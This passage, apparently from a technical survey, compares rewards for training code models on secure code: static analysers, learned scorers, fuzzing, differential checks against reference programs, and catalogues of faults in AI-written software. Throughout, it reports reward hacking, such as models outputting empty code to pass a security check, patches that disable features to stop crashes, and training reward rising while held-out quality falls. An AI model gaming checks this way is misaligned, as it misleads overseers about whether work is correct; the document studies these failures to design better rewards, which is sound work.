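FALCON's training experiment includes two rewards based only on reading the code as comparisons. The first, REAL, comes from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses a static analyser to follow data from untrusted sources, such as user input, to sensitive operations, such as a database query. A program gets a security score of 0 if the analyser finds a path without a recognised safeguard, and 1 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of this score and the share of tests passed. A program that can't run gets −1.

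Yao and colleagues also trained models with each part of the reward alone. These are the results for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, on held-out tasks from their dataset SecCodePLT+:

| Reward | Passes functional tests | Passes security check | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.8% | 36.0% | 3.7% |
| Tests only | 73.2% | 14.0% | 8.5% |
| Security check only | 7.3% | 92.7% | 7.3% |
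| Both | 58.5% | 79.9% | 39.6% |

Training on the security check alone produced programs that nearly always passed it but rarely did their task. In early experiments on another dataset, the model learned to output empty code or only comments. *PurpCode* (2025) reports the same failure in a different system, where models learned that writing no code always counted as secure. Its revised reward gives a full score only to secure answers that contain code, and 0.8 to answers that contain none, because the model should still be able to refuse malicious requests. An empty program can't crash either, so these results support the earlier theoretical argument that crash-only rewards favour programs that do less.

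The damage was smaller in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, training on the security check alone even raised the share of programs that passed the functional tests from 30 to 34 percent, though training on the tests alone raised it to 78 percent. A larger model may already write secure, working programs often enough for training to reinforce them.

Yao and colleagues' measurement of security was flawed because the static analyser that supplied the reward also graded the held-out programs. A model that had learned to exploit a gap in the analyser would therefore have received a high grade.

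*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to provide the score instead. The model divides a program into steps, usually at blank lines, and estimates the probability that each step is safe and the probability that it is vulnerable. The difference is the step's score r, between −1 and 1. The training labels came from static analysers, human experts, and comparisons between vulnerable functions and their corrected versions.

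To judge a whole program, the method takes a weighted average of the step scores in which risky steps count for more:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/τ).

The parameter τ sets how much weight the riskiest steps get. If a program's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6, their ordinary average is 0.37, but with τ = 1 the weighted average is −0.14 because the dangerous step outweighs the two safe ones. The model can score an unfinished program, which a fuzzer can't do. Yu and colleagues built it mainly to detect vulnerabilities and to choose between possible continuations, but they also suggest using it for reinforcement learning.

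### Training with FALCON as the reward

Le and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder on the 655 training tasks of SecCodePLT+. They sampled eight rollouts per task, went through the tasks 50 times, and repeated each configuration with three random seeds. The reward gave equal weight to the share of functional tests passed and a security score, and only the security score differed between configurations.

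FALCON gave a security score of 0 if the crash stage or a detector found a violation, and 1 otherwise. The score did not use the model judge, so every penalty came from a fixed rule applied to an actual run. To save time, another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a fixed set of probes for each task before training, targeting solutions from the untrained model.

The held-out check ran the benchmark's own functional and safety tests on 164 other tasks. No reward used these tests. The table gives Func-Sec@1 in percent. The combined rewards averaged the two security scores.

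| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| REAL + SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON + REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

All six configurations increased their own training reward, but the held-out results varied widely. FALCON beat REAL by 10.5 points with the smaller model and 11.6 with the larger one. For the smaller model, training on REAL or SecCodePRM eventually lowered the held-out score while the training reward kept rising. This is direct evidence of overoptimisation, in which a model gets better at earning the reward but worse at the intended task.

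Combining two scores based on reading the code didn't help, perhaps because they miss similar flaws, but adding FALCON to either one helped. SecCodePRM was the weakest reward alone but produced the best result for the 7B model when combined with FALCON. This may be because FALCON gives the same security score to every program that survives its probes, while SecCodePRM can still distinguish among them.

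The results are good evidence for basing a security reward on what a program does when it runs, but they are weak evidence about the value of crashes. The tasks appear to be in Python, judging by the code examples in the paper by Yao and colleagues. The weaknesses they list for these tasks, including path traversal, command injection and cross-site scripting, aren't memory errors, so the crash stage probably fired rarely. If so, most penalties came from the detectors. Le and colleagues didn't train a model without the crash stage, so its contribution is unknown. None of the six configurations used tests alone, either, so the table doesn't show how much any security term adds to a reward based on tests.

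Each target also has a fixed set of 5 to 10 probes, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer would run thousands of inputs and adapt them to each program. The probes can't respond to mistakes that first appear during training, since the attacker saw only the untrained model's solutions. Masud and colleagues describe an alternative, CURE, which trains the program generator and test generator together, using the results of running their programs and tests. Unlike a simple fuzzing harness, which only passes in bytes, a probe can set up files, symbolic links or a login session before it calls the program.

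An experiment to isolate the effect of crash feedback would need tasks in C or C++ and at least three rewards that differ only in their checks: tests alone, tests run with sanitizers, and tests with both sanitizers and fuzzing. Comparing the first two would show what sanitizers add on existing inputs, and comparing the last two would show what the search for new inputs adds. A large set of held-out functional tests would show whether the model had fixed its memory errors or had started to reject difficult inputs.

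### Credit for programs that merely run

The partial credit in SecureCodeRL, by Sijwali and Saha, includes credit for not crashing. The total reward is 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit. If Bandit finds nothing, the rewards are as follows:

| Program | Functional score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses but crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
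| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints a wrong answer to every test | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes half of the tests | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Passes every test | 1 | 1.00 |

A program that always prints 0 earns at least 76 percent of the maximum reward. Replacing a crashing program with this one raises the reward by 0.24, the same amount as replacing this one with a correct solution, and is far easier to find by random sampling. Partial credit can therefore help a model start learning, but a training system would need to reduce it once the model begins to pass tests.

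Sijwali and Saha also counted how generated Python programs failed on competitive-programming tasks. About 60 percent of the failures were wrong outputs, 25 percent were missing outputs, 8 percent were hangs, 5 percent were crashes and 2 percent were memory errors. On these test inputs, a crash oracle would detect only about 7 percent of the failing programs, or 15 percent if it also counted hangs. This fits the expectation that crashes reveal less in Python than in C or C++, where the corresponding shares were 19 percent or more.

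Their training results are too limited to show whether the partial credit worked. They tested each model on 20 tasks. The best version passed at least one test on one task, and the others passed no tests. Two of the three versions trained with reinforcement learning wrote fewer valid programs than the model they started from. The reported rewards also don't match the formula. The starting model wrote valid Python for 45 percent of the tasks, which should give it an average reward of at least 0.45, but the paper reports 0.40. The security term alone contributes 0.40, so the evaluation apparently left out the partial credit.

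### How weak tests distort training

In most of these rewards, only the tests check whether a program does its task. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the tests are too weak. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 10,000 random tasks from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. The average reward quickly approached 1, so most groups produced almost no update and the model learned little. Its average score on three coding benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7.

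The researchers then removed easy tasks and tasks with too few tests, which gave an average of 57.7. According to the paper's text, this was still below the starting model, but the results table shows a gain of half a point. Better tests for the remaining tasks raised the average to 58.8. These differences were small, but larger on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks. The model solved 15.9 percent of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 16.4 percent after training on the random tasks and 19.4 percent after training with the better tests.

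To produce those tests, a language model writes two programs for each task, one that generates ordinary, extreme and difficult inputs and another that checks them against the task's limits. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. The filtering is essential because 24 to 48 percent of the generated cases failed it, depending on the model. On a set of contest problems, the best version caught 95.6 percent of deliberately produced wrong solutions, while the original tests caught 89.3 percent. About 40 percent of those problems originally had five tests or fewer.

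High coverage doesn't guarantee that a test suite exposes wrong answers. A program with a wrong formula can execute every line on its first input and still give the right answer, so an input that exposes the error may add no coverage. Ye and colleagues needed smaller test suites to speed up training and first tried to choose tests by code coverage, which proved ineffective for contest problems. They then selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions. This cut the suites to about 20 tests each, a fifth of their original size, and the best version still caught 94.7 percent of the wrong solutions.

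## Finding wrong outputs by fuzzing: assertions and reference programs

A fuzzer can also check outputs, for example against a known correct solution like those Ye and colleagues used. The fuzzer saves any input that makes the process abort, so the harness can check each output and call `abort()` when it is wrong, which turns a semantic error into a crash. This requires no changes to the fuzzer, but the harness needs some way to tell whether an output is correct (the oracle problem).

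### Asserting a property of the output

In the earlier `read_field` task, program D never crashes but loses the last byte of a 64-byte field. Two lines in the harness can detect the loss:

```c
int r = read_field(data, size, out);
if (r >= 0 && memcmp(out, data + 1, r) != 0) abort();
```

The second line is an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever execution reaches it. This one requires the copied bytes to equal the bytes in the message. The seed corpus already contains a message with a 64-byte field, so D aborts on it unless the last byte is zero, matching the empty buffer.

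Program C, which returns −1 for every message, still passes because it never claims to have copied anything. To catch it, the harness must also work out which messages are valid:

```c
int valid = size > 0 && data[0] <= 64 && data[0] <= size - 1;
if (r != (valid ? data[0] : -1)) abort();
```

These lines complete the check, but it now contains nearly as much logic as the function it tests. Assertions save more work when an answer is easier to check than to find. A harness can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. For a route planner, it can check that the proposed route exists and that its stated length is correct, but it can't easily check that no shorter route exists.

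Leaving out one condition can make an assertion almost useless. For example, if the harness only checks that a sorting function's output is in order, a function that overwrites the whole list with zeros will pass. The harness must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

Fuzzing can miss a violation even when the rule is known. In Anthropic's trials, fuzzing found only one of 21 logic bugs, even though the model had the violated rule.

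### Round trips

Some functions come in pairs that undo each other, such as a compressor and a decompressor. For such a pair, decode(encode(x)) must equal x for every x, and nobody has to know what the encoded form should look like. The encoder for `read_field` is so simple that the harness can contain it. It puts a length in front of up to 64 of the fuzzer's bytes:

```c
uint8_t msg[65], out[64] = {0};
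size_t len = size > 64 ? 64 : size;
msg[0] = (uint8_t)len;
memcpy(msg + 1, data, len);
if (read_field(msg, len + 1, out) != (int)len ||
    memcmp(out, data, len) != 0) abort();
```

Program C fails on the first input, and D fails once a field has 64 bytes. Program B overflows its buffer on longer fields, but it now passes because this encoder never produces them. A round trip tests the decoder only on well-formed input, so the training system should also fuzz the decoder with raw bytes.

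Round trips are impossible for functions that discard information, such as `largest`, SHA-1 or a JPEG encoder. They also miss mistakes that both functions share. If a model writes both functions and uses the wrong byte order in each, every round trip succeeds but no other program can read the files. A compressor that copies its input unchanged also passes.

Testing a new encoder with an established decoder exposes mistakes that the encoder shares with its own decoder, provided that the established decoder is strict. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a check that was too lenient. RustMap, which uses a language model to translate C programs into Rust, had translated the compressor bzip2. RustMap's check ran the compressed files through a tool that salvages damaged archives before decompressing them with the original C program.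 The translation passed on RustMap's own test files, although every file it produced began with 5,000 zero bytes and the ordinary decompressor rejected them all.

### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing runs a second program, the reference, on the same input and aborts if the results differ:

```c
int want = reference(data, size, ref_out);
int got  = read_field(data, size, out);
if (got != want || (want > 0 && memcmp(out, ref_out, want) != 0))
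    abort();
```

If program A is the reference, this harness catches all three faulty programs. It has to compare the buffers to catch D, which returns the right length and differs only in the buffer. The table shows the verdict of each harness, assuming the fuzzer tries the relevant inputs and AddressSanitizer is on.

| Harness | A: correct | B: overflows on long fields | C: always −1 | D: drops a byte |
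|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Assertion that the copied bytes match | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Round trip | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Reference, return values only | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Reference, return values and fields | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Comparing more than the task specifies causes false alarms. For example, a correct program might copy part of an incomplete field before it detects the error and returns −1. The leftover bytes would differ from the reference's, but the task doesn't specify what the buffer should contain after an error. False alarms also occur when a task allows several right answers, two programs round decimal numbers differently, or the output depends on the time or on random numbers.

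EvalPlus (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of this idea on code written by language models. It mutated test inputs for coding benchmarks and compared the generated code's outputs with those of reference solutions. Hassnain credits it with showing that weak tests make generated code look correct more often than it is.

### Overfitted patches

Research on automatic program repair provides some of the best measurements of what a crash oracle misses. Before language models, repair tools such as GenProg and SPR tried many small edits to a faulty program and stopped at the first one that passed all the tests. Many of these patches overfitted the tests, passing them without fixing the bug, often by deleting the faulty feature. A code model rewarded for passing tests can fail in the same way.

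*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) introduces Opad, a filter for such patches. Opad uses AFL to mutate the developers' test inputs, which produced between 452 and 31,904 new inputs per bug. It then looks for crashes and runs Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors and leaks.

A large program usually has bugs besides the one under repair, so Opad can't reject every patched program that crashes. It rejects a patch only if some input makes the patched program behave worse than the original, for example by crashing where the original didn't. Without this comparison, Opad would have rejected correct patches for 53 percent of the bugs.

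Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches, or 75 percent, without using the correct outputs, but 248 of those rejections were for a single bug in the image library libtiff, and 238 of the 248 were patches from one tool that kept proposing new edits. For the other bugs, Opad rejected 73 of 179 overfitted patches, or 41 percent. Fewer than 30 of those 73 rejections came from crashes on fuzzed inputs. Most of the rest came from Valgrind, partly on the developers' existing tests.

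The other 106 overfitted patches survived. The study covered 449 patches, so 22 were correct, and Opad wrongly rejected three of these. Of the 125 patches that survived, 106 (about 85 percent) were therefore wrong.

Deleting a feature can cause a crash or memory error. Another libtiff bug made the program estimate missing data even for some well-formed images. The correct patch changes one number in a condition. An overfitted patch adds `&& 0`, so the condition is never true and the program never makes the estimate, even for malformed images that need it. Fuzzing produced such images and exposed the fault. Opad rejected 13 overfitted patches for this bug, which allowed SPR to continue to the correct one.

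This was the only additional bug that SPR fixed with Opad's help, raising its total from 11 to 12. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of the evidence in this field, separates the two results because rejecting many bad patches is useful only if the search then reaches a good one. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, penalising wrong rollouts helps much less if the model almost never writes a correct one.

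Detecting a bad patch often required an expected output that was not available. Yang and colleagues examined the fuzzed inputs by hand and found that up to 40 percent of those for a bug (2,310 of 5,967 in the highest case) were relevant to it. With a better oracle, these inputs might have exposed more bad patches. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) points out that Opad would probably reject fewer bad patches in Java, because memory checks contributed much of its success.

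### A few expected outputs

Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair*, measured how much a few expected outputs add to a crash oracle. Their tool, Fix2Fit, generates patches and test inputs together. The crash oracle alone removed up to 60 percent of the candidate patches for bugs from OSS-Fuzz. When the researchers also supplied the correct outputs for 5 to 10 of the generated inputs, the reduction rose to 93 percent.

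One of the paper's examples is a bug in the video library FFmpeg, which wrote past the end of a buffer while decoding an image. The code should have rejected the image if fewer than `width+4` bytes remained, but it tested for `width+3`. The repair tool found 1,807 patches that passed the available tests, and the paper follows eight of them. Fuzzing eliminated three because the patched program still crashed. Of the five that survived, two were correct and three were wrong.

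Two of the wrong survivors required `width+5` or `width+6` bytes. They never overflow the buffer, but they reject valid images, a shortcut that crash-based rewards were already expected to encourage. The fuzzer had already generated an input with exactly `width+4` bytes remaining. Specifying that the program should accept that one input would eliminate all three wrong survivors.

Fix2Fit also changes which inputs the fuzzer keeps. AFL discards an input that reaches no new code, even if two candidate patches behave differently on it. Fix2Fit keeps it, on the assumption that small mutations of the input will reveal further differences. A training system could similarly favour inputs on which programs from the same group of rollouts behave differently.

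*Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) describes a later system that still uses crashes as its oracle, because nobody knows the expected output for a newly generated input. One fuzzer adds patches to a pool, and another removes those that crash.

### Comparing a patch with the maintainer's fix

AutoPatchBench, the benchmark of security repairs that Meta released in 2025, does have a reference for every bug, because the project's developers have already fixed it. It contains 136 faults in C and C++ software. A patch has to pass three checks:

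1. The program compiles and no longer crashes on the original input.
2. Ten minutes of further fuzzing find no crash.
3. The patched program behaves like the developers' fixed version on inputs from the fuzzer.

The third check compares the programs' internal state as well as their final output. A debugger stops both programs in a function above both repairs in the call chain, then compares arguments, return values and local variables. This can reveal a difference before it affects anything the program prints.

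Meta tested several language models on 113 of the easier faults. Each model produced patches that passed the first check for about 60 percent of the faults, but patches that passed all three checks for only 5 to 11 percent. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rates were 61.1 and 5.3 percent.

Security experts then reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing:

| | Matches the reference | Differs from the reference | Total |
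|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Experts reject | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

Of the patches that passed the crash checks, 73 percent failed the comparison, and the experts judged 89 percent to be wrong. The comparison caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches and rejected none of the correct ones, although five correct patches are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. It raised the share of correct patches among those that passed from 11 to 42 percent, so most patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong.

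Some patches removed or changed code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause. Meta calls this cheating and saw it more often when the model retried within the same conversation. The comparison caught most of these cases.

Gaps in the comparison may explain how other wrong patches passed. If both programs ran out of time, the check counted them as equivalent. It also ignored values that changed between repeated runs and any field with "build" or "time" in its name. For some faults, the crashing input never reached the point in the reference where the debugger was supposed to stop, so there was nothing to compare.

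Meta suggests using these tools as a reward in reinforcement learning. The results support including the third check, since a reward based on the first two would have fully rewarded all 39 wrong patches. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write far better patches, but the difference between the checks doesn't depend on any one model. An undated evaluation by Vals AI similarly replays the crash, then compares the patched program with the maintainers' version on inputs the model hasn't seen.

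### Translations from C to Rust

Translation is an even better case for differential fuzzing, because the original program defines what the translation should do. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called Fluorine and tests it on 408 pieces of C and Go code from seven open-source projects. A language model translates each piece into Rust. A fuzzer then generates inputs, converts them into a form both programs can read, and compares the programs' return values and all the data they leave behind. A translation counts as successful if five minutes of fuzzing finds no difference.

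The best of five models, GPT-4o, succeeded on 47.3 percent of the pieces. Across all models, 40.3 percent of the failures were differences the fuzzer found, and 52.6 percent occurred because the system couldn't convert the data between the languages. Excluding these conversion failures, roughly two in five translations failed the comparison, even after up to five attempts. The study doesn't include the number of these that would have failed a crash check.

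Conversion problems make it hard to apply this check to thousands of tasks automatically. *RustAssure* (2025) reports that in a new experiment, only 10 of the 31 compilable functions that Fluorine translated passed its fuzzing stage, because the fuzzer crashed. RustAssure compares programs symbolically, using formulas that cover many inputs at once, and found 25 of the 31 equivalent.

*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generated harnesses more reliably for small C files, most of them from car software. The tool reads the C function's parameters, return type and global variables, then writes a harness that calls both the C and Rust versions through libFuzzer. It counts a crash only if the Rust version crashes and the C version doesn't.

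GPT-4o mini translated each of the 50 files in five independent runs. Counting only the first attempt in each run, it produced at least one translation that compiled for 88 percent of the files, but one that also passed the comparison for only 69 percent. When each run could make up to five attempts, with error reports in between, these figures rose to 100 and 79 percent. The model therefore produced Rust that compiled but never matched the original for about a fifth of the files.

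### What kind of mistakes remain

Hassnain's study gives the most direct estimate of how many translation faults cause a crash. It tested the published output of eleven translation systems on new inputs, compared the results with those of the original C, and found 160 defects, each a separate cause of wrong behaviour. By subtraction, 30 made the Rust version crash and 130 made it return or print something wrong. A perfect crash check would therefore have found 19 percent of the defects.

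That is the same percentage as in the C++ study by Mahmud and colleagues, but the samples differ. Many of these translations had already passed some check, which may have removed more of the crashing ones. Rust also stops at some errors that C would ignore, which shifts the percentage in the opposite direction.

The wrong outputs are often simple. One translated function computes n² where the original computes n(2n − 1), so it returns 9 instead of 15 for n = 3. Another system's version of the Unix tool `tail` prints the last three lines when the user requests the last three bytes. *RustAssure* describes a model that translated a C `switch` statement into a Rust `match` without allowing for a difference between them. Unlike `match`, `switch` continues into the next case unless the programmer stops it.

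The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. In 81 of these cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the defect. For example, one system tested its compressor on a million random inputs but never on an empty input, which made it fail. In three of the other five cases, including the bzip2 check described above, the check compared only part of the output. Another check read the exit code of a test suite that reported success even when its tests failed.

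Comparing outputs worked well when the comparison was complete and the fuzzer reached the right inputs. Hassnain found six defective translations among Fluorine's published files, but Fluorine's fuzzer had already rejected all six. The wrong versions had been released by mistake.

### When the assertion or the reference is wrong

A wrong assertion penalises correct programs. Yang and colleagues found one in libtiff that required a value to be at least zero, although the developers had since changed the function to handle negative values. The faulty program stopped before it reached the assertion. A correct patch let the program reach the assertion, which failed, so Opad rejected the patch.

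Expected outputs copied from the existing program include its mistakes, so assertions based on them can protect behaviour that a patch should change. The 2026 audit of patch correctness cites UnsatGuided, which adds generated tests to a repair tool. UnsatGuided reduced damage to existing behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but repairs became more complete in only two cases and less complete in two others.

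Reference programs also have bugs. In 12 of Hassnain's 160 defects, the Rust version matched a bug fix or a recorded expected output and the C program didn't. The study counts these as defects because it treats the C program as correct by definition. A reward built the same way would teach a model to reproduce the reference program's bugs.

If a C reference program has undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array, the C standard allows any result, so a different answer from the new program is not evidence of a fault. In a test of VERT, another translation system, thirty seconds of fuzzing per function reported failures in 24 of 36 functions known to be defective, but only 6 of those reports showed a real difference on an input for which the C program was well defined.

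Hassnain therefore accepts a difference only if the C program passes AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer under two compilers, and gives the same result at three optimisation levels and with both conventions for storing characters. A training system could run these tests on the reference once for a shared set of inputs, but it would also need to run them on any inputs the fuzzer generates during training.

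Model-written references are the most tempting option for tasks without a known solution, and their errors are especially harmful in training. Suppose a model writes a reference for `read_field` that wrongly rejects fields of exactly 64 bytes. In a group of eight rollouts, five are correct and three contain the same mistake as the reference. The correct programs fail the comparison and receive a reward of 0, while the other three receive 1. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.375 gives each correct program an advantage of −0.375 and each faulty one +0.625, so each update on this task makes the mistake more probable. Such shared mistakes are likely if the same model writes both the reference and the rollouts. In Le and colleagues' repair experiment, tests with model-predicted outputs brought no improvement, which is consistent with this problem.

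A check can also be correct and never run. In VERT's published harness for a tool called Kani, the two versions of the program received different inputs, so they could not be compared, and none of the 90 recorded passes had reached the assertion. Planting small bugs in a correct program and counting how many the harness catches would reveal this problem. Only one of the 34 translation systems in Hassnain's survey had tested its check this way.

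### When a reference is enough

In the earlier formula for the value of a clean run, c is the share of wrong programs that can crash. If a task has one right answer, a wrong program must differ from a correct reference on at least one valid input, so a complete comparison raises c to 100 percent. The value of the check then depends only on d, the share of wrong programs for which the fuzzer finds such an input.

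Hassnain's tests with planted bugs suggest how much d can vary. On small functions with numeric arguments from Fluorine's collection, the harness caught 88 percent of 632 planted bugs. On command-line utilities such as `tail`, it caught only 20 percent, and most of the bugs it missed were in code that no input had reached. If 70 percent of programs are correct before testing, passing a harness that catches 88 percent of wrong programs raises the probability of correctness to about 95 percent. Passing one that catches 20 percent raises it to only 74.5 percent, about as much as the crash oracle did when one wrong program in five could crash. Planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than a model's own mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

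For a small function with simple inputs, fuzzing against a trustworthy reference is almost as good as checking semantic correctness. For a large program, the reference still helps a great deal, but the result depends on how thoroughly the fuzzer explores the program.

A reference program exists when the task is to translate a program, make it faster, reorganise its code or implement a format that other software already supports. Training tasks from programming contests often come with accepted solutions. For some other tasks, an engineer can write a slow but simple program that is easy to get right and use it as a reference on small inputs.

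Most new programming tasks have no reference program. People usually ask for a new feature because no program provides it yet, and writing a reference for training would mean doing the work the model is supposed to do. A training system can still compare the rollouts in a group with each other. If two programs give different answers and the task allows only one, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Rewarding the majority answer would work when most rollouts are correct, but if six of eight programs wrongly drop the last byte of a 64-byte field, it would penalise the two that keep it.

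## Faults reported in AI-written and other real software

Many of the programs in the experiments so far were short exercises. Security firms and university groups publish lists of faults in working software, some of it written by models. Sorting such a list by fault class gives a rough estimate of what share of real faults a crash oracle could detect. The estimate will probably be too high, because the lists contain only vulnerabilities, the faults an attacker could exploit. They normally omit faults such as printing a wrong total, which a crash oracle wouldn't catch.

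### Flaws in 28 web applications

Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* covers 28 web applications. Theori, the security firm that sells the Xint scanner, published the results in July 2026. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 of the applications from scratch. Some are URL shorteners written to a careful specification, and the others are message boards that the researchers requested casually, without mentioning security. The 28th is Gnuboard7, a large content-management system written in PHP and JavaScript. Leano (2026) explains in *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* that people built the original version and AI then hardened it.

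The scanner produced 8,827 reports, which reduced to 513 distinct findings. Theori confirmed 434 of these as real flaws. The table merges some of Xint's 13 classes and adds the signal, if any, that a fuzzer could use to detect each class.

| Fault class | Small applications (196 flaws) | CMS (238 flaws) | Possible signal for a fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion, denial of service | 71 | 22 | Time or memory limit |
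| Resources not released | 9 | 1 | Memory limit over many calls |
| Race conditions | 10 | 20 | Rarely any |
| Input handling and miscellaneous | 10 | 12 | Sometimes an unhandled error |
| Access control | 22 | 66 | None |
| Path traversal, forged server requests and similar | 10 | 44 | None |
| Exposed data | 25 | 18 | None |
| Injection of scripts or commands | 3 | 41 | None |
| Weak secrets and authentication | 30 | 4 | None |
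| Debug mode, unsafe dependencies, spoofed requests | 6 | 10 | None |

The first two rows contain 41 percent of the flaws in the small applications, 10 percent of those in the CMS and 24 percent overall. None of Xint's classes is memory corruption, as expected for web applications, which are usually written in languages that manage memory automatically. Almost everything a fuzzer could flag here would therefore depend on time and memory limits.

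Even 24 percent is an overestimate. One common flaw is unbounded pagination, where a page loads every matching record from the database at once. The page responds immediately with ten test records, and the server runs out of memory only after an attacker adds a huge number of them. A harness that starts each run with an empty database would never add enough records to trigger the failure. A missing rate limit is even harder to detect, because the program promptly answers each of the fuzzer's thousands of requests, which looks like a clean run.

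A fuzzer also needs set limits to detect excessive time or memory use. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that models struggle with these flaws because handling them requires knowledge of the system's limits, such as the expected number of requests per second. That number is often not in the code, so a training task would have to provide it to both the model that writes the program and the harness that tests it.

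Nearly every project had a resource exhaustion flaw, so all the rollouts in a group might share it. A check that caught the flaw would then provide no learning signal until the model sometimes included a resource limit in its code.

A crash oracle would miss most of the 23 flaws that Xint rated critical in the small applications. Eleven involved exposed secrets, such as a default key that lets an attacker forge login sessions, and six came from debug modes or dependencies that let an attacker run code. At most four of the 23 belong to the first two rows of the table. An application with a default key runs normally, so neither a functional test nor a fuzzer would flag it.

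Access-control flaws accounted for 11 percent of the total in the small applications and 28 percent in the CMS. A message board only has to check that users edit only their own posts. In the CMS, someone may manage one board but not another, and hundreds of entry points have to enforce that limit. If one doesn't, the program makes an unauthorised change without reporting an error. Xint attributes the higher share to size, but the study included only one large application, and people wrote its original code, so some or all of the difference may come from faults that were already there.

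The counts deserve some caution. Xint describes all 434 flaws as proven exploitable in one place, but says in its caveats that nobody ran them as live exploits. The study also has no human-written applications for comparison. It relies on the firm's own product to find the flaws, and a different scanner might well have found a different mix.

### Injection flaws and slow patterns

Theori expected many injection flaws, in which an attacker's input runs as a command or script, and reported that they "barely showed up". That is true of the small applications, where they made up 3 of 196 flaws, but in the CMS they made up 41 of 238, or 17 percent.

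*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used Semgrep, a static analyser, to compare human and model-written programs. Semgrep flagged possible operating-system command injection 13,419 times in code from OpenAI's GPT and 2,243 times in human code. These warnings identify risky patterns without confirming that they are flaws, and the models and tasks differ from Theori's, so the two results can both be right. Still, it is unsafe to assume that models have stopped writing such code.

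A plain crash oracle wouldn't detect injection even with more fuzzing time, because a program that passes a user's text to the command line usually runs the command and exits normally. Jazzer and FALCON catch some of these cases only through special detectors that check for more than crashes.

Some faults in model-written code are much better suited to fuzzing. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) applied Semgrep to 675 code changes proposed by AI tools. The most frequent weakness was an inefficient regular expression, a pattern for matching text that can take extremely long on certain inputs. For example, the pattern `^(a+)+$` accepts any text made up only of the letter a. Given 30 a's followed by a b, a simple matcher tries all of the more than 500 million ways to divide the a's into groups before it fails. The input is only 31 characters long, so a fuzzer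 with a two-second limit has a realistic chance of finding something like it.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes two faults that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, introduced into open-source projects: an undefined variable in librealsense, a library for depth cameras, and a command-injection risk in hysteria2, a networking tool. The undefined variable causes a runtime error as soon as a test reaches that line, while the code with the command-injection risk can run on any number of fuzzed inputs without causing an error.

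### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks flaws in released software rather than in applications built for a study, as Theori's were. It searches CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, for faults introduced by AI-generated code. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it found 78, of which 43 were rated critical or high severity. Monthly disclosures rose from six in January 2026 to at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, though growing use of AI coding tools could explain much of the rise.

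Only one of the ten most recent entries would clearly exceed a fuzzer's limits. The PDF tool PDFME accepted a decompression bomb, a small compressed file that expands until the program runs out of memory. Most of the others involve access control, path handling or script injection. For example, two versions of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, let an administrator restrict a chat channel to a list of approved users, but admitted everyone if the list was empty. The program handled each message without error, so a fuzzer would not have reported the fault.

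The only entry for C or C++ describes an attack on wolfSSL, an encryption library, in which someone with physical access disturbs the chip while it computes. This isn't a memory error either, and fuzzing the program's input wouldn't reproduce the disturbance.

One in ten is a very rough figure. Five of the ten entries come from OpenClaw, and a language model verified all ten. The collection is also skewed towards some tools. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian magazine article, notes that the radar mostly picks up code that carries an AI tool's signature, and that it doesn't prove that AI writes more vulnerabilities than people do.

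### Fault classes by language

*The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports a similar share from a much larger survey. The survey used NOVA, an automated system built by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Over two months, NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects, regardless of who wrote them, and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Several language models read the code and identify possible flaws. Other agents then write an input or script to trigger each flaw and replay it in a clean environment.

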